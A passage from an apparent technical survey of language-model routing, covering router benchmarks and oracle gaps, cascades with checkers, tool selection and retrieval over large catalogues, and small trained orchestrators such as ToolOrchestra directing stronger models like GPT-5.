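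Lu and colleagues therefore tested 21 methods under the same conditions. Eighteen came from work published between 2023 and 2026, and three were standard baselines. They combined the methods with six encoders and used five benchmarks. The accuracies below are averages over the encoders at λ = 0.

| Benchmark | Models in the pool | Best method | Nearest neighbour | Spread of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
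| RouterBench | 11 | 80.39% | 80.39% | 0.04 points |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.38% | 68.36% | 0.07 points |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.51% | 67.16% | 0.52 points |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.12% | 82.08% | 0.23 points |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 86.85% | 86.78% | 0.21 points |

No method is clearly best. The top five are 0.22 points apart on average, and Lu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the pairs they could test. The ranking is about as close when cost is also counted. Nearest neighbour has the highest or second-highest score everywhere, although two other methods tie for the highest on Nine-by-30k. One router, based on the statistics of exam questions, did much worse, reaching only 52% on EmbedLLM.

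Even the best combinations of routing method and encoder trail the oracle by 10.6 to 29.4 points, depending on the benchmark. The oracle beats the best single model by 11.4 to 37.2 points. Comparing the two ranges suggests that the best routers achieve only a small part of that possible gain.

### Average strength and individual queries

Lu and colleagues suggest that routers mostly learn how strong each model is on average and little about which model will succeed on a given query. To test this, they looked at hard queries, defined as those that at most three models answer correctly or, in a larger pool, at most 30% of the models. The correct answers to these queries are spread across the pool, but the routers chose models in almost the same proportions as on all other queries, mostly picking the one with the best overall record.

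Hard queries make up only 14% of Nine-by-30k but account for about 65% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. Across the five benchmarks, their share of the gap ranges from 53.3% to 80.7%. Part of this follows from the definition of a hard query, because when at most three of the nine models are right, a random choice fails at least two-thirds of the time. The routers' unchanging preferences are therefore better evidence for the hypothesis than the size of the gap on hard queries.

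Two routers may pick different models for as many as 70% of queries, yet their accuracies typically differ by 0.3 to 0.6 points. When they disagree, often one succeeds and the other fails, but each router wins nearly as often as the other. This is roughly what would happen if both had learned the same coarse pattern and otherwise chose at random.

Lu and colleagues also checked every pair of models in which only one answered a query correctly, and counted how often a router gave that model the higher estimate. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time, and even a fixed ranking of the models from strongest to weakest would do better than that. On Nine-by-30k, nearest neighbour scored 66.5%, and the other 11 routers in this comparison scored between 63.7% and 66.7%.

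Better training and a larger encoder narrowed the routers' gap to the oracle only slightly. For eight of the router designs, Lu and colleagues increased the training set from about 23,000 queries to about 302,000, replaced an encoder of 110 million parameters with one of 340 million, and fine-tuned the encoder for routing. Together, the three changes raised accuracy by an average of 1.24 points, leaving the routers 13.27 points below the oracle. More data alone added 0.47 points, fine-tuning alone 0.42 and the larger encoder alone 0.13. A nearest-neighbour router with more data and the larger encoder, but no fine-tuning, scored as high as the average of the eight fine-tuned routers.

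This is strong evidence that a slightly better router of the same kind won't close the gap, but weaker evidence about how much can be predicted from a query. An encoder with 340 million parameters is tiny compared with the models whose success it has to predict, and it may not process a contract question well enough to identify why a model would fail on it. Supporters of the relocation objection would expect this, because they hold that a router needs much of the ability to answer hard questions in order to predict success on them.

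### How far the subject of a question goes

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in *LLMRouterBench*, using 33 models and 21 datasets. One of their two pools contains 20 small models with about seven billion parameters each. None is best at everything, as some lead in maths and others in code or logic. The other pool has 13 flagship models, including GPT-5, that differ widely in price.

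Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, quote these averages for the pool of small models:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.79% |
| RouterDC, a trained router | 61.33% |
| Best single model | 68.01% |
| Avengers, the best router, which groups similar queries | 71.94% |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 73.10% |
| Oracle router | 91.64% |

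A router that only recognised which test each question comes from could beat the best single model by 5.1 points, as the row for datasets shows. Avengers gains 3.9 points without training a neural network. The oracle gains 23.6 points, so knowing the dataset perfectly closes only about a fifth of the gap. Routing was again weak on the 410 queries that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly. Avengers got 24.6% of them right, but choosing a model at random would get at most 15%, so the router did pick up some information about them.

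In the pool of flagship models, several recent routers didn't beat the best single model, including the commercial router from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many suppliers' models. They also didn't reliably cut costs without losing accuracy. Flagship models are all good at most things, so it makes little difference which one a router picks.

*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) gives the type of task a much larger role. Lee ran 14 models on 294 questions covering seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi, repeated the test with identical settings, and counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times. The best single model answered 245 questions correctly. For 29 of the questions it missed, at least one other model was correct. Assigning one fixed model to each type of task gained 21 of these 29, and choosing a model for each combination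 of task and language gained two more, leaving six.

The controller in this test is a lookup table with seven rows. Lee also reports that a table of this kind answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, while the best single model cost $7.69. A company with a few well-defined kinds of work could build such a table in an afternoon once it had the test results.

Lee's figure of 21 out of 29 is probably too high to generalize. He picked the best model for each task type using the same questions he used to score the table. With 14 models and 42 questions, the top model's score is partly luck and would probably drop a little on new questions. Each task type also comes from a single source, so the table may reflect which model suits a particular dataset rather than the type of task. Lee states both limits.

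Even so, the difference from Li and colleagues' result is too large for luck alone to explain. Choosing the best model for each task, again in hindsight, closes 72% of the gap in Lee's pool and 22% in theirs. The strict scoring rule explains only some of this difference, because the figure is still 61% for a single run in Lee's test. A more likely reason is that Lee's pool includes some of the strongest models of 2026, which fail on few questions outside their weak subjects. Li and colleagues' twenty small models fail often and on scattered questions, so the oracle can nearly always pick one that happened to be right.

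The results of Lu and colleagues fit this explanation, since their nine models differ greatly in strength and the gap persists within subjects. The best router was 15.6 points below the oracle on the reading and question-answering part of Nine-by-30k, and 6.5 points below it on maths. Knowing a query's subject brings a router close to the oracle in some pools, as it did with the maths and law models, but helps much less in others.

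### How much of the gap is luck

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose two identical models each have a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of each other. An oracle that picks a correct answer whenever either model gives one would score 84%, because both models fail only 16% of the time. No router can gain any of those 24 extra points, because there is no difference between the models for it to learn.

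Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, tested a pool close to this extreme. They trained one model for images and text five times on the same geometry problems, changing only the random seed. Each of the five resulting models answered each of 240 test problems 16 times. A model counted as solving a problem if its success rate on that problem was at least 10%. The oracle solved 11.3 percentage points more of the problems than the best single model.

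They then shuffled the recorded answers for each problem among the five models, which removed any real difference between them. The average gap was still 9.6 points, so chance could produce most of the apparent specialisation. When they used half of the answers to pick a model for each problem and the other half to score it, the gap shrank to 2.0 points. They note that their test could have missed small real differences.

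Lu and colleagues collected ten answers from each model to every test question in Nine-by-30k and counted a model as correct if most of the ten were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so about 93% of the gap between it and their best router remained. This suggests that luck plays a small part in that gap when the models in a pool really differ.

The check has two weaknesses. A model with an even chance of success can still get a majority of its answers right by luck, and the oracle will then pick that model. Lu and colleagues also kept the router's score from the original single answers, although the majority rule would probably have changed that score too. Luck may account for well over 7% of their gap, but the one-point drop makes it unlikely that luck explains most of it.

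The amount of luck also varies with the task. *VidRouteBench* (2026) compares systems and settings for generating video from a text prompt. When the best option for each prompt was chosen on one random seed and scored on another, 47% of the gap remained. A trained router also achieved some gain, apparently because a prompt's text indicates whether a cheap setting will be good enough. The same analysis found almost no predictable specialisation among twelve closed models in RewardBench, a benchmark for models that judge answers.

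Luck also affects training, because a router learns from records of which model answered correctly. *Label Uncertainty in LLM Routing* shows that a query can seem suitable for a small model in one run but not in the next, or not after a harmless change of wording.

Grading errors can make the best accuracy a router could reach look lower than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that if every model in a pool fails on a question, no router can help with it. The project page *CO · FAILURE* later reports on 16 maths questions that all 67 models in a pool seemed to get wrong. All 16 were grading errors, such as a reference answer that no response could match.

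### Real differences that a router can't predict

A difference between models can be perfectly repeatable and still be useless to a router, as in the pool where one module always answers "yes" and the other "no". The same thing can happen on multiple-choice tests. Suppose eight models know nothing about the subject, and each always gives the same guess to the same question. With four options per question and unrelated guesses, the oracle would score about 90%, because at least one model would be right on that share of the questions.

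Shihab and colleagues separate three quantities that people often confuse. The first is what the oracle gains over the best single model. The second is what the best conceivable router could gain from the query alone, and the third is what a trained router does gain. If Z is the information available before the choice and Rₘ is 1 when model m is right, the best conceivable router has an accuracy of

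E[ maxₘ P(Rₘ = 1 | Z) ].

The best conceivable router picks the model with the highest probability of success given the query. The oracle picks the model with the highest actual result, Rₘ, after the fact. For the two identical models, the formula gives 60% for the router and 84% for the oracle.

Shihab and colleagues tested eight models with up to seven billion parameters on four benchmarks. The oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points, and their statistical method confirmed a real gap on all four. The best router recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of that gap. On MMLU, the best single model scored 60.7%, the router 63.0% and the oracle 91.3%. The tests had only 200 or 300 questions each, and after allowing for having tried eleven policies, Shihab and colleagues couldn't rule out that the best one gained nothing.

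Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, so repeatable lucky guesses probably account for part of this gap. But as Shihab and colleagues stress, a weak router doesn't prove that the query contains no further information. It may only mean that nobody has found how to extract it.

Cakiroglu and colleagues worked out how accurate a router has to be before it is worth having. Let D be the share of queries on which some models in the pool succeed and others fail, and e the share of those on which the router picks a model that fails. If L is the oracle's lead over the best single model, then

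gain over the best single model = L − D × e.

A router's choice affects the result only on the queries in D, which some models get right and others get wrong. Suppose D contains 20% of all queries, and an oracle that always picks a correct model when there is one scores 8 points higher than the best single model. The best single model is then right on 60% of D, so a router has to be right on more than 60% of D to beat it. In the geometry test, the threshold was 51.8%.

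They also added five smaller models to the pool, which produced statistically detectable differences, but the routers still gained nothing. In another experiment, they altered the records so that a visible feature of each problem determined which model was better at it. A router then gained 7.9 of the 14.6 points available, so the routers could find a specialist when the query indicated which one to use.

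One reported result suggests that queries may contain more of this information than the usual encoders can extract. icompaas' *Routing research*, a company's annotated list of papers, describes a router from Nvidia that uses a language model's internal activations as it processes the query, before it generates any output. The list, a secondary source, reports that this router closed about 45.6% of the gap to the oracle at best. If this figure holds up, the plateau is partly a limit of small encoders. The router would then work much like a mixture-of-experts gate, which makes a simple choice after a large model has processed the input.

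### Deciding after an attempt

Lu and colleagues conclude that routers may need evidence from the models' attempts. The established way to use such evidence is a cascade, which tries a cheap model first and calls a stronger one if the answer looks unreliable. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that their influential cascade, FrugalGPT, could match the best single model at up to 98% lower cost.

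A cascade uses a checker to tell good answers from bad ones, instead of predicting from the query whether a model will succeed. Its results depend heavily on the checker's accuracy.

Suppose a small model costs 1 per query and answers 70% of queries correctly, while a large model costs 10 and answers 90% correctly. The large model is right on 96% of the queries that the small one gets right and on 76% of those it gets wrong. If the checker itself costs nothing, three different checkers give these results:

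| System | Queries sent to the large model | Average cost | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 100% | 10 | 90.0% |
| Checker that accepts answers at random | 31% | 4.1 | 76.2% |
| Checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones | 31% | 4.1 | 88.0% |
| Perfect checker | 30% | 4.0 | 92.8% |

The middle checker cuts the cost by 59% but loses two points. With a perfect checker, the cascade is better than the large model alone, because it keeps the small model's right answers on queries the large model would have got wrong. A random checker makes the cascade nearly 14 points worse than the large model. Checking also adds a cost, and a checker that costs 6 per query would use up the entire saving.

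For some tasks, a good checker is easy to build. A program can run code against a set of tests, for instance. For other tasks, developers rely on signs of doubt, such as the probability a model assigns to its answer or whether it gives the same answer when asked again. Using these signs requires no understanding of the subject, but they fail when a model is confidently wrong. If the small model misses the cap on the penalty, it may answer 6% every time, and only a checker that finds the cap will reject that answer.

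Shihab and colleagues tested several ways of choosing an answer after all eight models had responded. Their best result came from a verifier that reads the answers. It scored 89.3% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 88.7% for the best router and 87.3% for the best single model, but it did not help on the other benchmarks. In an earlier pilot on school maths problems, a rule based on the models' confidence corrected some wrong answers, but accuracy fell by 3 points because the rule replaced more right answers with wrong ones.

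Li and colleagues tested FrugalGPT and other methods on flagship models, where several recent routers failed to beat the best single model. Large savings from cascades are most plausible when the models differ greatly in price and many queries are easy.

A system can also let the small model write the first few lines of an answer, then decide whether to let it continue or hand over to the large one. This takes less computation than a complete attempt, and the opening can reveal problems that the query doesn't, such as a quotation from the wrong clause. Lu and colleagues suggest using such partial outputs as an input for future routers, though they haven't tested this. The controller would still have to recognise that the clause is the wrong one.

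The objection that routing only moves the difficulty is weakest for cascades on tasks whose answers are easy to check reliably. On tasks without such checks, much of the difficulty moves to the checker.

### The GPT-5 router

The best-known query router was part of ChatGPT. OpenAI presented GPT-5, launched in August 2025, as one system with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chose between them. The choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard". OpenAI said it would keep training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand.

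This router's task was easier than that of most routers in the benchmarks. The reasoning model was generally the stronger of the two, so the router mainly had to determine whether a query needed the extra time and computation. A mistake meant either that the user waited unnecessarily while the reasoning model handled an easy question, or that the fast model gave a worse answer to a hard one.

The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the automatic switch had failed for part of the previous day, making GPT-5 seem much less capable. Many users objected to losing the older models. Within a week, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying customers and added a menu with automatic, fast and thinking settings.

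Altman said a few days after the router's launch that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Most of these users had presumably never chosen one by hand, so the router gave a stronger model to people who wouldn't have looked for it. OpenAI also had to use more computation for each answer from a reasoning model.

In December 2025, *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had removed the automatic router for users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, while customers on the more expensive plans kept it. This left the choice of model to most users, whose questions now went to the fast model unless they selected the reasoning model. Someone asking what a supplier owes may not realize that the question is hard before the fast model gives a wrong answer, or even afterwards.

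## How language models choose tools

A language model with tools chooses among them while it works on an answer, whereas a query router makes its choice before any model has started. The language model can also choose again after a tool returns a result. It has to decide whether to call a tool, which one to call, what arguments to give it, and what to do with the result.

The controller here is usually a general language model, so the designer has already accepted that the controller needs broad ability. How much difficulty the tools remove is still an open question, and the answer differs between decisions.

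### One word problem, four decisions

Suppose a model with a calculator, a calendar and a search engine receives this school problem, which *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses as an example: Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. How much does she earn?

- **Whether to call a tool.** A strong model can do this sum unaided, so a call may only add delay. If the wage were $12.37 and the time 53 minutes, the calculator would be safer.
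- **Which tool.** The problem doesn't mention a calculator, and a crude matcher might pick the calendar because of the word "hour".
- **What arguments.** The calculator can't read the problem, so the model has to write 12 × (50 ÷ 60). For this it needs to know that an hour has 60 minutes and that pay rises in proportion to time.
- **What to do with the result.** The calculator returns 10, which the model has to report as $10. If the model had written 12 × 50, the calculator would have returned 600 just as reliably. The model would then have had to notice that nobody on this wage earns $600 in 50 minutes.

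The calculator does the multiplication and division, but the model still has to translate the words into an expression. The calculator is more useful when the arithmetic is harder than the translation.

Cheng and colleagues tested separately how well models form expressions and how well they calculate the values, using the now old Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. When the models had to answer immediately, they made fewer mistakes in forming expressions than in calculating. Letting four of the models write out intermediate steps (chain of thought) raised their accuracy by an average of 58.7 points in calculation, but by only 6.7 points in forming expressions with letters in place of numbers. A calculator would therefore have removed the larger difficulty for these models, but forming expressions was still a considerable one. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model formed a correct expression for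 45.7% of the problems, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so for 76.8%.

The two skills also occur at different depths inside the Llama model. On simple problems, layers 13 and 14 translate the problem by determining which operation it needs, and layer 18 computes the answer. When Cheng and colleagues took the internal state from a problem about x − y and inserted it into a problem about 5 + 3, the model's answer changed from 8 to 2. A network therefore translates before it calculates even without tools, and a calculator replaces only the calculation. The objection that modularity moves the difficulty into the controller doesn't quite fit this case, because the network already had to translate the problem.

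### MRKL and Toolformer

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) presented an early explicit design for a language model with expert modules. A router sends each input to an expert, such as a calculator, a database or a specialised language model. If none of them fits, the input goes to a general language model. Developers can add an expert by retraining only the router.

The paper doesn't address how the router should choose among experts and focuses on extracting the arguments, the inputs an expert needs. In its experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters extracted the numbers and the operation from a question and passed them to a calculator, so every error was a wrong number or a wrong operation. After training on 40 single-digit additions, the system correctly answered every test addition, with numbers of up to nine digits. GPT-3, which had no calculator, got 80.4% of three-digit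 additions right and 9.3% of five-digit ones.

Changes of wording caused more trouble than large numbers. A system trained on numbers in digits scored 15.6% on numbers written as words, though training on words raised this to 98.8%. A system trained on questions with one operation answered most questions with two correctly, but it got only 1% right when the question asked for a sum that included a product, such as 2 plus the product of 4 and 8. The calculator could have evaluated 2 + 4 × 8 if it had received the expression. Karpas and colleagues concluded that there is "no free lunch, but that lunch is in many cases affordable". But their questions came from fixed templates and were much easier to translate than the problem about Weng's pay.

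Toolformer, which Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, developed at Meta, learned when to call tools from ordinary text. It was based on GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and had a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search engine and a question-answering system. Its training data came from four steps:

1. GPT-J, prompted with a few examples, inserts possible tool calls into ordinary text.
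2. The system runs each call and records the result.
3. It keeps a call only if the result makes the text that follows easier to predict.
4. GPT-J trains on the text with the remaining calls included.

The rule in the third step is to keep a call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ.

L⁺ is the model's prediction error on the next few tokens when it has seen the call and its result. L⁻ is the smaller of its errors with no call and with the call but no result. The threshold τ is the minimum improvement required. The first token after the call gets a third of the weight, and later tokens get less, with none after the fifth.

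Suppose a text contains the statement that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. The model might give "29" a probability of 2% without a tool call, and 80% when the text also includes the call's result, 400 ÷ 1,400 = 0.29. The error on that token falls by ln(0.80 ÷ 0.02), or about 3.7, and a third of this is about 1.2. If the call makes no other token harder to predict, it passes a threshold of 1.

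The rule can reject correct arithmetic that answers the wrong question. In one text, 85 patients, or 23% of a group, went to hospital, and the model generated a calculator call dividing 85 by 23. The calculator returned a meaningless 3.70, and the call scored slightly below zero. But the rule gave a fairly high score of 0.92 to a Wikipedia search for "Fast train success" that returned an irrelevant passage about a pop song.

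On three sets of maths word problems, Toolformer scored 40.4%, 29.4% and 44.0%, while GPT-J alone scored between 5% and 10%. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored between 10% and 20%. Toolformer used the calculator on 97.9% of the problems but got more than half of them wrong. Calculators almost never get basic arithmetic wrong, so most of these failures probably came from translating the problem into a calculation or from the limit of one call per problem. In smaller versions, tools other than the search engine gave little benefit until the model had about 775 million parameters. Even simple tool use therefore needed some general ability, though a model of that size is tiny by current standards.

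General models trained for "function calling" have now replaced both systems. In the usual arrangement, as described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developer puts descriptions of the tools into the prompt, and the model writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. A surrounding program runs the request and returns the result. The developer can also force the model to use a particular tool, so that the model no longer decides whether to use a tool or which one.

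### When not to call a tool

Models often call tools they don't need. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built 18 test environments that mix tasks requiring a tool with tasks the model can do alone. Their method for avoiding unnecessary calls reduced calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. The best simpler method with similar accuracy reduced calls by only 4.2%. Sun and colleagues argue that models already have the information for this decision before they start reasoning. If so, the decision adds little to the controller's work, just as a mixture-of-experts gate adds little to the work of the network that computes its input.

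An unnecessary tool call can also make an answer worse. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) examines tool-free answers that a language model judge had rated fully complete. When the answering model used a tool anyway, 11.4% of these answers got a lower rating.

Sometimes none of the available tools fits the request. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, tested whether models can choose between calling a tool, asking the user for more information and saying that the tools can't meet the request. They found that the leading models of the time had a lot of room for improvement. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when every tool on offer was irrelevant, the top models correctly made no call 80.2% of the time on average, and the error rate for open models was as high as 37.5%.

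*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) hypothesizes that models tend to call a tool whenever the details in a request fit the tool's parameters, even if the tool does something else. In one of its examples, a user asks about PlayStation games, but the only tool checks games for the Nintendo Switch. Similarly, the purchasing office might ask for the penalty on a €40,000 order that came 12 days late when the only tool calculates loan interest. The tool would accept the amount and the number of days, then return a plausible but wrong figure. The paper also points out that tests mostly use irrelevant tools whose parameters don't fit the request, so a score such as 80.2% may be too optimistic.

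To correctly decline to use a tool, the controller has to understand the request and what each tool does, but it doesn't have to be able to do the task itself. Seeing that a loan calculator can't determine a contractual penalty is much easier than finding the penalty clause and the cap.

### Hundreds or thousands of tools

Choosing a tool gets harder as catalogues grow, and they have grown quickly since the Model Context Protocol gave models a standard way to connect to tools. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song et al., 2026) reports that about 10,000 servers were offering tools through the protocol within 13 months.

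Each tool description in the prompt takes up part of the model's context, the limited amount of text it can process at once. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an Anthropic example in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had asked anything. Li and colleagues, working with Alibaba Cloud, measured how many of the company's tools fit into several models' contexts. Gemini 3 Flash had room for 774 and Claude Opus 4.5 for 125, but an assistant for just one of Alibaba's security services needs more than 921.

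Models choose tools less accurately as the number of tools grows, even before the context is full. On ToolBench, a public benchmark, a model chose the right tool 92.4% of the time from 15 tools but 78.2% of the time from 640. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) identifies similarity between the options as the main cause of such declines. A controller can easily tell a calculator from a calendar, but it may confuse a cloud company's dozens of tools that each change a slightly different network setting.

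Developers therefore add a retrieval step that picks a short list of tools for the language model to choose from. This step is itself a kind of router, often a small one. *MassTool* (2025) gives 110 million parameters as a typical size. Alibaba's retrieval step ranks the tools twice, once by comparing an embedding of the request with embeddings of the tool descriptions, and once by looking for matching words. It then scores each tool by adding up 1/(c + rank) over the two rankings, where c is a constant, and passes the 15 highest-scoring tools to the language model.

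With 3,616 tools, Li and colleagues obtained these results. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Retrieval method | Right tool among the 15 | Model chose the right tool | Right choice when the tool was listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and matching words | 98.2% | 81.6% | 83% |
| Embeddings only | 83.1% | 72.1% | 87% |
| Retriever trained on ToolBench | 78.6% | 70.6% | 90% |

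Fifteen tools picked at random would include the right one only 0.4% of the time, so a simple procedure can narrow the catalogue most of the way without understanding the request in depth. Choosing from the shortlist is harder. With the best retriever, the right tool was missing from the list for 1.8% of requests, but the language model chose the wrong tool for 18.4%, which is about nine in ten of the errors. These figures come from the operator and describe its own catalogue, where tool names contain useful technical terms.

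The retriever trained on ToolBench found nearly all the right tools on that benchmark but did much worse on Alibaba's catalogue. Requests that contained little more than an identifier also caused problems, because they gave a retriever almost nothing to match. Rewriting requests using rules based on knowledge of the company's products raised recommendation accuracy from 80.8% to 99.7%. People or models with that knowledge have to supply the rules, so some of the difficulty moves to the stage before retrieval.

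Retrieval works less well on broad public catalogues. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, tested it on 7,615 tasks with 43,215 tools. The best embedding model put every required tool in its top ten for only 32.1% of tasks, partly because requests share few words with the descriptions of the tools they need. Its ranking score, which is higher when the right tools are nearer the top, was 33.8 out of 100. Adding an instruction about the kind of tool required raised the score to 42.7, but a language model had written these instructions to match the correct tools. Poor retrieval also reduced GPT-3.5's success rate in one part of ToolBench, by 11.4 points to 50.6%, when a retriever's choices replaced a hand-picked set of tools.

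Part of the problem was the scoring, which counted some suitable tools as wrong. In *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for historical events on a given date. Five tools could have answered it, but the benchmark accepted only one. They split 7,360 requests into sub-tasks and found that 67.9% of these had at least one equivalent tool that the benchmark counted as wrong. Accepting the equivalents raised the ranking scores of eight retrievers by 5 to 7 points on average. They used a Qwen retriever to help find the equivalents, which may have favoured Qwen models. The three Qwen models gained the most in one of the three tool categories.

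Interchangeable tools make the controller's job easier, since any of them would do. But choices can depend on one another. If one tool returns an access code for a particular service, the next tool has to belong to that service.

Zhu and colleagues also gave the retrievers each sub-task separately instead of the whole request. For tools that are code functions, the ranking score of one retriever, NV-Embed-v1, rose from 52.1 to 87.8. For web services, it rose only from 38.1 to 41.1. These gains are a best case, because the model that split the requests had already seen descriptions of the correct tools. Still, much of the difficulty of finding code tools seems to come from splitting the request, which is the general model's job. *Tool Retrieval Bridge* (2026) similarly finds that vague requests make retrieval worse, and proposes a model that rewrites them first.

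Some recent systems let the model search more than once. Alibaba offers its retriever as a tool that the language model can call whenever it needs to. *ToolSearcher* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to search in several rounds, and reports better results than other methods on tasks that need repeated searches and combinations of tools. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) tests a system on a pool of 1,897 tools. If a call fails because an input is missing, the system can search for a tool that supplies the input, then try again. Repeated searches make it easier to recover from an early mistake, but the model has to recognise the mistake and write a better search request.

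### Facts and actions outside the model

Some tools provide things that a model can't supply itself, however capable it is. Schick and colleagues asked models questions such as what day of the week it was 30 days ago. GPT-3 got 0.8% of them right, and Toolformer, which could look up the date in its calendar, got 27.3%. A larger model without a calendar would have the same problem, because its training data can't contain today's date. The same applies to an exchange rate that changed this morning. A model also needs tools to take actions, such as placing an order with a supplier.

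The controller could not have done all of these tools' work itself. It comes closer with a calculator, since a capable model can do many sums unaided, but the calculator does them exactly and with almost no computation.

The controller still makes the fourth decision, which is what to do with the result. Toolformer could get the correct date from its calendar, but it still got nearly three-quarters of the date questions wrong because it also had to count back from that date. On another test, about facts that change over time, the best method would have been to look up the date and pass it to the question-answering tool, but Toolformer used the calendar for only 0.2% of the questions. It could make only one call per question, and its training data contained no examples of using one tool's output as another's input.

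Actions also make the other decisions riskier. If the purchasing office's model sends the calculator a wrong expression, it can send another, but if it sends the supplier a letter demanding a 6% penalty when the contract caps it at 5%, the office may have to apologise. The ordering system and the mail server will carry out mistaken requests as well as correct ones, so the controller has to get the arguments right before it calls the tool.

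The objection that modularity only moves the difficulty is therefore most convincing for a tool's arguments and results, which the model must interpret itself when the tool is simple. A calculator accepts only an exact expression, so the model has to translate the problem into one first. A tool that is itself a stronger language model can accept the problem in words and do that translation.

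## Small controllers that direct stronger models

Since 2025, researchers have built systems in which a small trained language model directs much more capable ones. These systems are the most direct test of the claim that a controller has to be as capable as its modules. If the claim were true, a small model would waste the larger models' abilities, because it couldn't tell what a hard question requires.

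### How ToolOrchestra trains a controller

Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, most of them at the chip company Nvidia, trained an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters. They started from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B. The orchestrator can call basic tools such as web search and a code interpreter, models that specialise in maths or code, and general models such as GPT-5. It works in turns:

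1. It reasons in writing about the state of the task and what to do next.
2. It calls a tool and writes the input, which for another language model can be a question in words.
3. The surrounding program runs the call and adds the result to the orchestrator's context.

This repeats until the task ends or the orchestrator reaches 50 turns.

The orchestrator reads a short description of every tool, so it doesn't have to discover by itself what each one is good at. To describe the language models, Su and colleagues collected the models' attempts at ten random training tasks and had another model summarise them.

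During training, the orchestrator attempts each task several times, and reinforcement learning makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. A failed attempt gets a reward of zero. A successful one gets a weighted sum of its correctness, cost, speed and number of calls to each tool, with each measurement rescaled to between 0 and 1 across the attempts. The weights represent a user's preferences, so someone who wants to protect private data can give a high weight to searching local files.

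Suppose a user gives correctness a weight of 1 and low cost a weight of 0.5, and the orchestrator makes three attempts.

| Attempt | Answer | Cost | Rescaled cost score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 10 cents | 0.8 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 |
| B | Right | 30 cents | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1.0 |
| C | Wrong | 5 cents | 1 | 0 |

The average reward is 0.8, so training strongly favours the choices in A, slightly favours those in B and discourages those in C. The orchestrator gains nothing from a low cost if its answer is wrong.

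Su and colleagues also varied the available tools and their prices between training tasks. Always calling GPT-5 would fail whenever GPT-5 was missing, so the orchestrator had to choose tools using their descriptions and prices.

### A weak model in charge of GPT-5

Su and colleagues tested the orchestrator on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. The costs below are averages over this test and FRAMES, a test of factual questions.

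| Controller | What it could use | Correct | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Basic tools | 4.7% | 1.3 cents |
| Qwen3-8B | Basic tools and other models | 30.6% | 27.6 cents |
| Trained orchestrator | Basic tools and other models | 37.1% | 9.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | Nothing | 23.4% | 6.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1% | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools and other models | 21.2% | 17.8 cents |

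Qwen3-8B can answer very few of these questions itself, even with a search engine and a code interpreter. After training, the same model directs a system that answers 37.1% of them. Training may also have improved the model's own answers, but very unlikely by thirty percentage points. The strongest version of the relocation objection, that a controller must be able to do all of its modules' work, is therefore false for this system.

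Most of the improvement didn't require any training. Qwen3-8B went from 4.7% to 30.6% once it could call other models. Su and colleagues found that it relied heavily on GPT-5, which is a sensible policy for a weak model that can call a strong one. Training added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two-thirds.

GPT-5 did worse as an orchestrator than it did with no tools at all. Su and colleagues attribute this to its delegating most of the work to GPT-5-mini, a cheaper and weaker model. A controller can therefore be capable of answering hard questions itself and still control badly, because deciding when to delegate is a different skill. A larger model doesn't automatically have that skill. Llama-3.3-70B, with almost nine times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, scored only 19.7% as an untrained orchestrator.

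The trained orchestrator is only two points more accurate than GPT-5 with basic tools. These are the developers' own results on models from 2025, and they reported no margins of error. The saving is more convincing, since the orchestrator cost less than a third as much.

### Does the pool set the level?

If the large models supply most of the system's ability, it should perform worse with weaker ones. Su and colleagues gave the trained orchestrator a different pool, without GPT-5, of models it hadn't used in training. Claude Opus 4.1 was probably the strongest of these. The table compares the orchestrator with the strongest model in each pool when that model had only basic tools.

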